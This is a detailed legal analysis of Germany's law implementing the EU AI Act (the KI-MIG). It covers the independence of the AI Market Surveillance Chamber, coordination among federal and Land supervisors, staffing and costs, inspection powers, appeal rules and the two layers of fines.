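The Länder must also comply with Article 74(8), as the government stresses in the memorandum. Each Land therefore needs either its data protection authority or another body that meets the directive's conditions to supervise police AI, and cannot simply give the job to its interior ministry. The Länder have to arrange this without the extra year the Bundesrat requested.

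A Land that does not want to build a new independent body can give the role to its data protection authority, which already has to meet the directive's conditions. If most Länder do so, data protection authorities will supervise most AI in German policing, even though the federal government refused to give them this role at the federal level.

The Bundesrat was particularly worried that delays could endanger the police's work maintaining internal security if several authorities had to assess the same system. It wanted central supervision, and argued that a federal authority has to supervise the Federal Police's AI in any case. In its reply, the government accepted that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays could hamper the police. But it stood by its constitutional objection and recommended close coordination instead.

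### Why the data protection authorities did not get the role

In the memorandum, the government gave three reasons for keeping the Chamber at the Network Agency. Splitting supervision between authorities would make it harder for companies and public bodies to know whom to deal with. Data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, so they might interpret the AI Act differently from the Network Agency. AI specialists are also scarce, so the authorities would compete for them and each have to build up its own expertise.

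Braun and colleagues preferred the federal data protection commissioner. They accepted that dividing responsibilities could cause difficulties, but thought expertise in fundamental rights mattered more in this field. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as promote innovation. Article 74(8) singles out uses that are especially sensitive for those rights and explicitly names data protection authorities as an option. Braun and colleagues rejected the idea that the commissioner deals only with fundamental rights, because the office also monitors how companies organise and control their data processing.

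They also wanted to involve the commissioner in the regulatory sandboxes and in supervising other sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition and workplace monitoring.

The question came up again at the Bundestag hearing of 23 March 2026. Sombetzki (2026), who gave evidence for AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation that studies automated decision-making, called for involving the data protection authorities instead of creating the Chamber. She acknowledged the Network Agency's experience in coordinating authorities, but argued that independence and expertise matter most when the state uses high-risk AI. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026), the experts also included Klaus Müller, the Network Agency's president, who would chair the Chamber if it were created. Four days later, the Bundesrat proposed a compromise,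 asking the government to consider involving the data protection authorities in the Chamber, but the government did not adopt it.

Industry was more favourable. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), KI Bundesverband welcomed the Chamber in principle. It expected a specialised and technically competent supervisor to promote uniform enforcement and give companies legal certainty.

The government's argument against divided supervision became much weaker when the bill left most police AI to the Länder. Data protection authorities also still check how police handle personal data, so a federal police force with a facial recognition system has to deal with two supervisors anyway. The argument about specialists is stronger, because the Network Agency needs AI experts for its other tasks under the AI Act and the Chamber can use them too. But the Chamber still has to find expertise in fundamental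 rights, which the data protection commissioner already has.

### Whether the Chamber is independent enough

The government bases its case for the Chamber's independence partly on how its members are appointed. The federal president, Germany's head of state, appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, which is one of the procedures the directive allows. The law on the Network Agency regulates their terms of office, reappointment and which other activities they may not combine with the post. The government considers these arrangements, together with the ban on instructions, sufficient to ensure independence.

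The main difficulty is that the same three people also run the Network Agency. According to the bill's section on costs, part of the agency is under the digital ministry's technical supervision, which normally includes the power to give instructions. The president may therefore have to follow the ministry's instructions on recruitment software but be free to ignore its views on police software. The ban on indirect influence forbids the ministry from using one role to put pressure on the other, but this would be hard to prove. This was also the core of the Left's objection in the Bundestag debate on the bill.

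Braun and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal criticism, argued that the Chamber might be a committee within an authority rather than an independent authority. They also noted that it may lack the separate public budget that the directive requires. The enacted law did not change this. The directive also requires an authority to choose and have its own staff, but the Chamber borrows employees who later return to their normal posts.

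Braun and colleagues were also concerned about the members' qualifications. The directive requires members to have experience, particularly in protecting personal data, and national law must specify the qualifications they need. The law on the Network Agency had no such requirement, so Braun and colleagues suggested copying the rule that applies to the federal data protection commissioner. Adding a requirement would have been easy, but section 4 of the KI-MIG doesn't contain one either.

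Their objection that the Chamber would not take part in European cooperation under the directive is less convincing, because that cooperation concerns applying data protection law, which is not the Chamber's task.

The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "complete independence" strictly. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, partly because the managing member of Austria's data protection commission was a federal official under supervision and the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery. The case concerned an older directive, and the Chamber has better safeguards because its borrowed staff answer only to its members. But the ruling shows that a ban on instructions may not be enough to make an authority independent if its organisation ties it to the government.

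The Bundesrat thought the Chamber might breach EU law and asked for another review, so that Germany could avoid infringement proceedings. The government replied that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the Chamber met the requirements, but it did not answer the individual objections. It had considered making the whole agency independent or creating a fully independent department within it, but chose the Chamber after weighing the legal requirements against practicality. Some members of the Bundestag still favoured a separate department, like the one in Germany's law implementing the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a commentary by the international law firm Simmons & Simmons.

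The Chamber probably meets the conditions on appointment and instructions, but whether it meets those on budget, staff and qualifications is much less certain. Parliament could have settled most of these doubts with a few more provisions.

### Whether a new body can be "designated"

Article 74(8) refers to an authority that a member state has "designated" under the directive's conditions. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes that this wording arguably presupposes an existing authority, whereas the KI-MIG created the Chamber as a new body. If so, the Chamber would have no valid legal basis for its decisions. Other language versions of the AI Act are more open, and the firm expects the question to arise once the Chamber starts making enforcement decisions.

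The argument has some support in Article 70, which distinguishes between establishing and designating an authority. But nothing obvious prevents a state from creating a body and then designating it. Article 74(8) is also meant to ensure independence, which does not depend on an authority's age.

A more serious version of the objection is that the Chamber sits inside the Network Agency. The government reads "authority" broadly and sees no harm in housing an independent unit in an existing institution, as long as nobody can supervise or instruct the unit. Braun and colleagues doubted that EU lawmakers had this in mind, because they thought the explicit mention of data protection authorities pointed to bodies that specialise in fundamental rights.

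### Whether every supervisor must be fully independent

Under Article 70(1), all national authorities must exercise their powers under the AI Act "independently, impartially and without bias". Simmons & Simmons report that legal scholars disagree on whether this requires the same complete independence as for data protection authorities. The KI-MIG expressly guarantees complete independence only to the Chamber, though the Network Agency and the other supervisors also make decisions that affect fundamental rights, for example when they examine recruitment software.

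If Article 70(1) required complete independence, Germany would have to change much more than the Chamber. The digital ministry could no longer instruct the Network Agency on AI, and many product inspectors in the Länder would have to leave their ministries' chain of command. The Finance Ministry could hardly take over cases against its own tax authorities.

A lower standard than the directive's is more likely. Ordinary market surveillance authorities must meet the same requirement of independence and impartiality under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspection, and ministries supervise many of them. Article 74(8) would also add little on independence if every supervisor already had to meet the directive's conditions. But even under the lower standard, a ministry could not order an authority to drop a justified case for political reasons.

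## How the authorities coordinate, and whether they have the staff

Nobody can give instructions to all of Germany's AI supervisors, so they can reach different conclusions about the same AI system. To keep their decisions consistent, the KI-MIG relies on advice, shared information and a few central offices, all at the Federal Network Agency, which is itself a supervisor.

### What the Coordination and Competence Centre can do

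Section 5 makes the Centre responsible for helping other authorities with complex decisions when they ask. For example, if a Land's toy inspectors have to judge whether a talking doll's training data are suitable but don't know enough about AI, they can ask the Centre, which can consult other federal authorities and outside experts. The inspectors still make the decision and may disregard the advice. Notifying authorities and the national accreditation body can also ask for help, as can machinery inspectors when they deal with AI.

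The Centre also has to coordinate the authorities and "work towards" uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector, such as what counts as an AI system. This duty doesn't oblige any other authority to follow the Centre's answers. Kilian told the Bundestag that the agency's guidance would not bind the Länder authorities.

The Bundestag responded in June with two additions. The Centre now also provides training, general information and recommendations on how to inspect AI systems. It can also set up a federal and Länder committee on AI, in which the market surveillance authorities coordinate their work. The law, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, does not require the Centre to create this committee and contains no rules on voting or on the legal effect of its decisions. It does not list data protection authorities as members, although one could join if its Land has made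 it an AI supervisor.

The committee could become very large. Each Land can name a single contact for the supervision of its public bodies and another for media AI, which would limit the numbers. The Länder have no such option for product inspectors, where the Bundesrat's committees had counted more than fifty authorities. In DIHK's *Stellungnahme Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the chambers of commerce estimated that without the exception for insurance and investment brokers, at least 450 more bodies would have become AI supervisors. These are the offices that license the brokers, and some belong to municipalities with little more than 1,000 inhabitants.

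The chambers wanted a stronger Centre that publishes its guides, model texts and answers to common questions. One chamber suggested that the Centre convene an advisory board at least once a year, with seats for small and medium-sized companies. Section 5 requires the Centre to regularly involve business, trade unions, civil society, researchers and the Länder, but doesn't specify how. It also doesn't require the Centre to publish the advice it gives to individual authorities, so a company may never learn how a similar case went in another Land.

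### The single point of contact

Under Section 6, the Network Agency is Germany's single point of contact under the AI Act. All market surveillance and notifying authorities must tell the agency their tasks and contact details, and report any changes without delay. The agency passes enquiries on to the right authority.

The government's bill already required the agency to make the authorities' electronic addresses public. The chambers of commerce asked for an up-to-date public overview of all the authorities, and the Bundestag added a sentence requiring the agency to publish their names, tasks and addresses on its website. This list may be the most useful part of section 6 for a company that is unsure which authority supervises its product. It doesn't settle doubtful cases, however, because an authority's description of its own tasks doesn't decide where those tasks end.

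Most of the authorities' reports under the AI Act also go through the agency, on mandatory electronic forms. Although the agency is the single point of contact, BaFin can report directly to EU institutions and other member states if there are legal reasons against using the agency. Warnings about AI systems that break the rules in more than one country go through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health instead.

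### One complaint, from a parent to the deciding authority

Suppose a state school holds online exams with software that uses pupils' webcams to detect nervousness. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons. A mother wants to complain but doesn't know which authority is responsible.

The mother can send her complaint to the Network Agency, which section 8 makes the central complaints office. The agency has to run an accessible and user-friendly complaints system. Because the school is a public body of the Land or municipality, the agency forwards the complaint to the authority that the Land has designated, or to the Land's single contact if there is one. The agency must tell her that it has passed on her complaint and which authority is responsible.

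If the complaint also raises a question for one of the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act, for example about discrimination, the agency sends it to that body too. Section 8 does not require the agency to tell the complainant about this second step.

She could also have written directly to the Land authority, which would have kept the complaint and sent the agency a copy. Such copies should give the agency an overview of complaints across the country. If she had written to BaFin by mistake, BaFin would have had to forward the complaint to the agency.

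The Land authority now investigates. It has to involve the data protection authority, since the software processes pupils' faces, and it can ask the Centre whether measuring nervousness counts as emotion recognition. If it concludes that the school is breaking the law, Section 9 requires it to inform the body that oversees the school and give that body a reasonable time to comment before acting. The authority can skip this hearing if delay would be dangerous or the public interest requires it. It can then order the school to stop using the software, but it can't fine the school.

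The hearing rule is stricter for law enforcement authorities, because the supervisor can never skip the hearing. The Chamber therefore has to let the Federal Police's superiors comment before it acts against an AI system, even in an emergency. The "reasonable" time to comment could presumably be very short in an emergency.

Section 8 sets no deadline for dealing with the mother's complaint and doesn't require anyone to tell her the result. The chambers of commerce had proposed that the complaints office confirm receipt within 7 days and report the outcome within 30, but parliament did not adopt this. By contrast, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority must inform the complainant of the progress or outcome within three months, or the complainant can go to court. The mother may therefore learn more from a parallel complaint about her child's data than from her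 complaint about the AI system.

### Sharing information with other regulators

An AI system can break several laws at once. If the Network Agency examines a recruitment tool and finds that it stores applicants' data unlawfully, that is a matter for the data protection authority. If competing firms use the same software to set their prices, the case may also concern the Federal Cartel Office. Section 9 requires the market surveillance authorities to involve both regulators, and the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act, whenever a case concerns their fields. Authorities with overlapping responsibilities in a case must also tell each other what measures they intend to take before they act.

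The authorities can exchange personal data and trade secrets if this is strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act and the KI-MIG, and can use what they receive in their own proceedings. It is less clear whether a data protection authority could base a GDPR fine on documents that a company gave to its AI supervisor. The limit on exchange suggests that it could not request them for that purpose alone, but the permission to use them has no such limit, so companies should probably assume that documents they give to one authority may reach another.

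Section 10 covers cybersecurity in more detail. If the Cyber Resilience Act authority suspects that a high-risk AI system is not secure enough, it informs the AI supervisor, which decides whether to act and reports back on the result of its examination. The Network Agency and the Cyber Resilience Act authority jointly write the criteria for these examinations. For financial firms, BaFin writes separate criteria, which both other authorities must agree to. Until Germany designates the Cyber Resilience Act authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) fills that role.

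The DIHK complained that the government had replaced the BSI, which an earlier draft of section 9 had named, with an authority that didn't yet exist. It wanted the Network Agency and the BSI to run joint inspection programmes so that companies wouldn't face the same checks or file the same reports twice. Common criteria should prevent contradictory demands, but two authorities can still ask for the same documents.

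### If two authorities disagree

The authorities could disagree about the school's software. The Network Agency probably supervises the private company that sells it, while the Land authority supervises the school. The agency might consider the software banned, and the Land authority might think it only measures attention, which is not an emotion. Both would have to share their findings and cooperate in good faith. The Centre could propose an answer, and the committee could discuss it. If the two authorities still disagreed, each would decide for itself, and the KI-MIG has no procedure for resolving the conflict.

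The courts would then settle the question, but only if someone sued. The vendor could challenge the agency's order, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the EU. This could take years, during which schools in one Land might go on using software that its maker is no longer allowed to sell. A dispute between two federal authorities is easier to resolve because the cabinet can settle differences between their ministries, at least where the supervisors' independence permits it, whereas the federation and a Land have no common superior.

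Authorities can also disagree about who is responsible, for instance for a savings bank's recruitment tool. The complaints office has to decide which authority is responsible before it forwards a complaint, but section 8 does not make that decision binding on the recipient. The KI-MIG's only rule for a deadlock lets the Finance Ministry take over cases against federal tax authorities and the VBL. The law has no rule for a deadlock over BaFin's cybersecurity criteria, which need the agreement of three authorities.

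The GDPR has a stricter system, the consistency mechanism, which Kilian recommended as a model. When a company's data processing affects people in several member states, one authority takes the lead and sends a draft decision to the others, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach that in time, and its decision binds the authorities.

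However, this mechanism settles disputes between countries. When German data protection authorities need a common position for the Board, federal law lets them decide by simple majority. For purely domestic questions, they rely on the Data Protection Conference, a voluntary body that can't bind its members. Kilian cited the conference as evidence that voluntary coordination often fails to prevent differences in enforcement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can decide whether a national measure is justified. Lawmakers designed this procedure for objections from other member states, so a French authority can trigger a decision on a German order more easily than a German Land authority can.

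Kilian proposed that a lead authority, usually the Network Agency, work out a position on important questions. Under this "comply or explain" approach, a Land authority could depart from that position but would have to give its reasons openly and notify the Centre. He did not ask for the Centre to have the power to overrule the Länder.

The proposal would have fitted the German constitution better than a binding power, which would have raised the objection to federal control that the government made elsewhere. It would also have been compatible with the Chamber's independence, since a duty to give reasons is not an instruction. Its main effect would have been to reveal disagreements early, before companies discovered them through conflicting orders. Parliament adopted the less demanding part of Kilian's request, general guidance, and left out the duty to explain. Under the GDPR, a majority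 of the Board can bind fully independent authorities, so parliament could perhaps have gone further.

### Posts and costs in the bill

The budget overview in the bill by the Bundesregierung lists these additional needs at federal level:

| Federal body | Additional posts | Yearly cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | 12.5 |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | 13 | 2.5 |
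| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS) | 8 | 1.5 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | No number given | 1.0 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | 1.0 |

About half of the Network Agency's cost, 6.3 million euros, is for running its IT, a regulatory sandbox and the connection to the EU's database. The agency also needs a one-time 3 million euros to set these up. The table adds up to about 18.6 million euros, while the bill puts the federal share of administrative costs at just under 16 million. The bill's estimate is probably lower because it leaves out most overheads. BaFin is not in the table because it recovers its costs from the firms it supervises. It can therefore pay for new AI staff without competing for federal budget money.

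Of the agency's 43 posts, 33.2 are for specialist work and 9.8 for support functions such as administration. The specialists have to supervise AI systems, staff the Chamber and the Centre, handle complaints, run the sandbox and advise companies. In June the Bundestag gave the agency more work, including the training offers and a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. The lead committee did not discuss the costs, according to its report.

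Kilian doubted that 43 posts would be enough. He pointed out that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has about 55 employees, even though its remit is somewhat narrower and Spain's AI industry is much smaller. The comparison is imperfect because BaFin and the Länder do part of the work in Germany, but it still shows that the estimate is modest.

Kilian also cited surveys suggesting that 20 to 40 percent of the AI systems companies use could be high-risk. Two of them date from 2022 and 2023, before the AI Act's final text introduced exemptions for narrow preparatory tasks, so the true share may well be lower. Even so, his proposed method is sound. He wanted the government to work out how many high-risk systems are on the market and how long each case takes, and to let the number of posts grow without new budget negotiations. He also found no sign that the plan allowed for the agency's work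 on technical standards, which needs specialists for many committees at once.

The Länder and municipalities bear about two thirds of the yearly cost, but the government estimated their one-off costs at only 28,000 euros, or less than 2,000 per Land. This figure makes sense only if existing authorities can take on the work with the equipment they already have. That may be true of product inspectors, but a Land that has to arrange independent supervision of police AI will find it hard to get started with so little money.

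### What the agency and the Länder have set up

The bill created no posts and left them to later budget rounds, in which the ministries were to offset the additional needs within their own budgets. On 26 August 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on services and platforms. She described a huge gap between the agency's current staff and the number it has calculated it needs. This area of work seems to include AI, since she lists the AI Act among the new tasks, along with EU laws on online platforms and data. It is not clear how much of the shortage concerns AI.

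Parliament can still add posts to the government's budget. Otherwise the agency has to take people from other work, which would be difficult because its other digital tasks are growing too. The Bundestag's resolution on the KI-MIG calls for regular reviews of the agency's advice to companies and for performance indicators, but only "within the available budget".

In its announcement of 29 July, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) said its AI Service Desk was already operating, with an online tool that gives companies a first estimate of how risky an AI system is. The Centre, the contact point and the complaints office have legally existed since that day, but it is much less certain how many people work in them.

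The technical inspection organisations were mainly concerned about speed. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from the day the Bundesrat let the law pass, welcomed the decision to concentrate market surveillance at the Network Agency and called for capable supervision and notification processes to be built up quickly. The association's members test and certify products, so they have a commercial interest in fast notification. Manufacturers depend on it too, because they can't get a required outside check until an authority has authorised someone to carry it out. The chambers of commerce also warned that companies would lack people to turn to if the agency took too long to build up its staff, and asked that it be adequately equipped in practice.

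Staffing could also be a problem in the Länder if they give the supervision of their public bodies to their data protection authorities. KI Bundesverband doubted that all of these authorities could provide the necessary staff.

According to the Network Agency's announcement, the Länder can also delegate the supervision of AI systems to the agency. The announcement names no Land that had done so, and as of early December 2026 it remains unclear whether any has. It is also uncertain how they could legally do so, because parliament did not adopt the clause on such transfers that the Bundesrat had requested. Delegation should be easiest for AI in products. Delegating the supervision of AI used by schools or police forces would face the government's own constitutional objection.

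### The evaluations due in 2028 and 2029

The government originally planned a single evaluation after three years. The chambers of commerce thought this was too late for such a fast-moving technology. The Bundestag wrote the evaluation into section 19 of the law and added an earlier one.

The federal government must carry out the first evaluation by 29 January 2028, 18 months after the law took effect. It covers the authorities' experience with their tasks, their cooperation and the practical application of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, so the authorities will have little experience of enforcing them by then. The evaluation can show more about whether complaints reach the right authority and whether the Centre's advice is useful.

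In the second evaluation, due by 29 July 2029, the government will assess whether the structure works effectively, supports innovation and avoids bureaucracy. It has to consider the views of companies, consumer organisations, employers, unions and civil society. For both evaluations, it has to involve the Network Agency, a representative selection of the other AI supervisors, and the data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities. It then reports to the Bundestag. Section 19 does not require an independent evaluator, so the government will be evaluating a structure it designed.

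According to the Bundestag resolution, its digital committee will discuss the law every six months with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research, so parliament does not have to wait for these reports. The digital ministry also has to report to the Commission every two years on whether the German authorities have enough money and staff. Section 19 mentions the authorities' resources only for the second evaluation, so the government could leave staffing out of the first.

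## Inspections, fines and appeals

Section 11 of the KI-MIG gives all market surveillance authorities, from the Federal Network Agency to the toy inspectors of a Land, the same basic powers. Most of these powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on product inspection, and the AI Act adds a few specific to software. Authorities with other powers, such as BaFin under banking law, keep them.

### From a request for documents to a ban

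An investigation will usually begin with a letter. The authority can require a company to hand over documents, technical specifications and data that show whether an AI system complies with the AI Act. If the system is high-risk, the provider must also give access to the data it used for training and testing. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system and other tests have not shown whether the system complies.

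Authorities can also investigate without the company's knowledge. The EU regulation lets them buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart to see how they work. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the memorandum to the government's bill envisages anonymous test purchases online and in shops. An inspector could, for example, subscribe to a recruitment tool and submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

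If the authority finds a breach, it normally tells the company to correct or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. The company first has at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is urgent. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system. According to the federal government's memorandum, a system that falls under one of the AI Act's bans has to leave the market immediately.

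The memorandum adds that these powers do not cover the official acts of the supervised bodies. An authority can therefore stop an asylum office from using unlawful software, but it cannot reverse an asylum decision that officials made with that software.

### Visits, remote access and outside helpers

Officials can enter business premises, land and vehicles without notice. Section 11(3) limits this to normal business hours, except where they have to prevent an urgent danger to public safety and order. The same paragraph expressly restricts the constitutional right to the inviolability of the home, because that right also protects business premises and a German law that restricts a basic right has to name it. Searches are distinct from entry, and the constitution generally requires a judge's order for them.

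For most AI systems, remote access will be more useful to inspectors than a site visit. Section 11(2) lets authorities inspect and test systems remotely, including through programming interfaces, which allow one program to send queries to another. An inspector could send thousands of test cases to a credit scoring system and compare the results. The AI Act already allows this "where appropriate", and the government wanted to remove any doubt that German authorities may do it. The KI-MIG sets no technical conditions for such access, so companies and authorities will have to work out in each case how to protect other customers' data.

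Authorities can also bring in outsiders to help with technical work. Authorities with few AI specialists will probably rely on this heavily. The AI Act binds these outsiders to confidentiality, but section 11 has no rule on conflicts of interest, such as when the only available expert also advises a competitor of the company under review.

A firm supervised by BaFin must reimburse the cost of its AI inspection, including the cost of any outside helpers. The KI-MIG contains no comparable rule for the other authorities.

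### Classified material and tax data

Section 11(5) protects confidential sources, such as police informants, and classified material at public bodies. Market surveillance authorities may collect or process such data only in individual cases where they need it for their work, and they must then take the special precautions that apply to it.

The memorandum describes this exception narrowly, giving the example of concrete evidence of a particularly serious breach. The statute's wording is broader and requires only that the authority need the data. This could lead to disputes between the AI Market Surveillance Chamber and the Federal Police, and section 11 has no procedure for settling them.

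Companies must hand over trade secrets and can't use this paragraph to withhold them, but the authority must keep them confidential. Tax offices must also disclose data covered by tax secrecy if a market surveillance authority explains why it needs the data.

### When an appeal suspends an order

Under Germany's general rules on administrative procedure, a company that challenges an official order does not have to obey it while the challenge is pending. Section 11(7) makes only a few exceptions. Orders from BaFin take effect at once, including any coercive payments it threatens or imposes, as do orders from product authorities about AI in certain radio equipment and medical devices.

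The exception, under which appeals have no suspensive effect, is limited to radio equipment and medical devices. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt names only the provisions for these products, and Technology's Legal Edge read the draft the same way. The memorandum confirms this reading. The laws on these two product groups already rule out suspension, while other product laws do not, and the government wanted AI orders to follow the rule that applies to the product. Some summaries describe the exception too broadly. Simmons & Simmons write that it covers AI systems under the product laws in Annex I, which would include lifts and toys.

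If an inspector orders a manufacturer to withdraw an AI system that analyses X-rays, the manufacturer must comply even if it sues, whereas a lift manufacturer that sues over its door sensor can normally keep selling it while the case is pending. The exception may cover more products than its wording suggests, because many devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are also radio equipment.

The government justified BaFin's special position by arguing that the public is sensitive to any doubt about the stability of financial markets. Most of BaFin's orders under banking and insurance law already take effect immediately, and the government wanted BaFin's AI orders to do the same. This argument is convincing for credit scoring at a large bank, but less so for a marketing chatbot at a crowdfunding platform.

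Other authorities can order immediate enforcement case by case, but must give written reasons. The company can ask a court to restore the suspension, whether an authority or the law itself has ruled it out. The Network Agency would very likely order immediate enforcement against a banned practice such as emotion recognition at work. If it did not, the employer could continue the practice while the case was pending, whereas a lender that BaFin had ordered to stop social scoring would have to stop during that time.

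### Two layers of fines

The large fines come from Article 99 of the AI Act, which the memorandum treats as directly applicable in Germany. Each has a fixed maximum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover:

- up to 35 million euros or 7 percent for banned practices
- up to 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other breaches, such as unsafe high-risk systems or missing labels on deepfakes
- up to 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving authorities or conformity assessment bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request

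For most companies the higher of the two figures is the limit. For small and medium-sized firms it is the lower one.

Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for breaches that Article 99 does not cover. They apply to:

- providers that do not give an authority the documents or automatic logs it asks for
- deployers that do not assess a system's effects on fundamental rights when they have to, or do not report or update the assessment
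- conformity assessment bodies that do not pass on required information, for example about certificates they have refused
- deployers that do not explain a decision to a person it affects

The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. German authorities can't fine public bodies, so only the private providers and firms face this fine.

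The fine for a refused explanation applies to high-risk systems in biometrics, education, employment and essential services. For example, a bank customer who was refused a loan because of an AI score can ask what part the score played. Section 15 mentions negligence for the other offences but not for this one. Under general German law, an authority can therefore punish only an intentional refusal, so a bank that loses the customer's letter would not face this fine.

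Under the two layers of fines, an incomplete answer can bring a larger fine than no answer. A provider that ignores a request for documents faces a fine of 50,000 euros under section 15, while one that sends an incomplete answer could face 7.5 million under Article 99. However, providers must also be able to demonstrate on request that their systems comply, and one that ignores the authority could be fined up to 15 million euros for failing to do so.

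Simmons & Simmons also list a failure to maintain technical documentation among the 50,000-euro offences. But Article 21 of the AI Act, which they cite, is about handing documents over. A provider that never wrote the documentation breaches one of the main high-risk requirements and faces the much larger fine.

A few duties seem to carry no fine. One is to promote AI skills among staff. Another is registration in the national register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the Bundestag added in June without extending section 15.

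### What this means for two companies

Suppose one company has an annual turnover of 40 million euros and fewer than 250 employees, and does not belong to a larger group. It counts as a medium-sized firm under the EU's definition. Another has a turnover of 2 billion. Their maximum fines are:

| Breach | Turnover of 40 million euros | Turnover of 2 billion euros |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 2.8 million | 140 million |
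| Most other breaches | 1.2 million | 60 million |
| Misleading information | 400,000 | 20 million |
| Offences in section 15 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The smaller company's limit is 7 percent of turnover, or 2.8 million, because this is lower than 35 million. Without the special rule, it could be fined 35 million, almost a whole year's turnover. The larger company's limit is also 7 percent of turnover, or 140 million, because this is higher than 35 million. The percentages are the same for both, so the rule mainly protects small firms from the fixed amounts.

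The number of employees can matter as much as turnover. With 300 employees, the smaller company would no longer be medium-sized under the EU definition, but it would probably still benefit from the lower limit. The Digital Omnibus (Europäische Union, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*, 2026) extends several forms of relief to "small mid-caps", companies just above the old threshold that have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million. A subsidiary of the 2-billion company would not benefit, even if its own turnover were only 40 million, because the definition takes the whole group into account.

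General German law halves the section 15 maximum fine of 50,000 euros to 25,000 euros for negligence. But if a company gained more than 50,000 euros from the offence, the authority can exceed the maximum to take away the profit.

All these figures are upper limits. Under Article 99, authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how large the company is and whether it cooperated. They must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. A company that has paid a data protection fine over a recruitment tool can therefore ask for a lower AI Act fine over the same tool, but may still have to pay one.

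### How German fine procedure changes

The AI Act does not regulate the procedure for imposing fines, so section 16 applies Germany's Administrative Offences Act, with some changes. Each supervisor imposes the fines in its own field.

Normally, a German authority can fine a company only if it can attribute the offence to one of the company's managers. The most important change is that Section 16 drops this requirement for the large fines, so an authority does not have to find out which executive approved an unlawful system. It still has to show intent or negligence.

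The KI-MIG lets authorities fine a company without identifying a responsible manager, and Parliament has probably avoided a long dispute by including this rule. In 2021 a Berlin court ended proceedings over a data protection fine of 14.5 million euros against the property company Deutsche Wohnen because the authority had not identified such a manager. Two years later, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that EU data protection law does not allow this requirement.

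If a company objects to a fine, the case goes to the public prosecutor and then to court. The prosecutor can normally drop a case alone, but section 16 requires the consent of the authority that imposed the fine. The government justified this requirement by citing the importance of the fines and the independence of market surveillance.

A company has to challenge a fine in an ordinary court but an order in an administrative court. If it fights both over the same AI system, the two courts could disagree about whether the system is lawful. For fines from the Network Agency, the competent court is apparently the local court in Bonn, where a single judge would decide even on a fine of 140 million euros. In data protection cases, fines above 100,000 euros go to a regional court, but the KI-MIG has no such rule.

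A company does not have to pay a fine until the decision is final. This also applies to banks, because section 11(7) removes the suspension only for BaFin's orders.

The government seems to expect few cases. It estimates that the Network Agency will spend 2,656 hours a year on fines, less than two full-time posts. A single dispute with a large technology company could take up much of that time.

### Whether a compliance system still reduces a fine

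Many German companies have a compliance management system, a set of internal rules, training and controls to prevent breaches of the law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has accepted that an effective system can reduce a fine. It based this on sections 17 and 30 of the Administrative Offences Act, which section 16 of the KI-MIG mostly excludes for the large fines. Simmons & Simmons consider it unclear how the courts will now apply this case law.

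A compliance system will very probably still help, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider how far the company was responsible, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. The article also lists cooperation, self-reporting and steps to limit the harm as factors. The legal basis has changed, but a company that tested its hiring tool for bias every month and stopped using it when a test failed has a good argument under either law.

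However, what counts is likely to become more specific. Test records, named people responsible for oversight and a working procedure for reporting errors should carry more weight than general training on corporate ethics, which shows little about how a company controls an AI system. The older case law still applies directly to the 50,000-euro fines.

### Why authorities can't fine public bodies

Section 17(2) rules out fines of any size against public bodies of the federation and the Länder. If a private school and a state school both use banned emotion recognition software, only the private school can be fined.

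The memorandum presents this as a clarification under Article 99(8) of the AI Act, which requires member states to regulate "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies. Simmons & Simmons point out that the article does not mention "whether" authorities may fine them. The GDPR expressly leaves both questions to the member states. EU lawmakers knew the GDPR's wording and did not use it, so member states arguably may limit such fines but not abolish them.

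Article 100 of the AI Act provides some further support for this argument. It allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine the EU's own institutions, so lawmakers clearly did not consider fines against public bodies pointless. But "to what extent" can ordinarily include "not at all", and lawmakers could have written plainly that every member state must fine its own authorities if they had wanted that. The German reading is defensible, but the question remains open until the Court of Justice decides it.

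The usual practical argument for exempting public bodies from fines is that a fine only moves taxpayers' money from one public budget to another. That is true, but a fine also attracts attention and reduces the budget of the office responsible. Without fines, supervisors depend on orders and on the public body's superiors. German law also generally rules out coercive payments against federal authorities, so if one ignored an order, the supervisor would have little left except political pressure and publicity.

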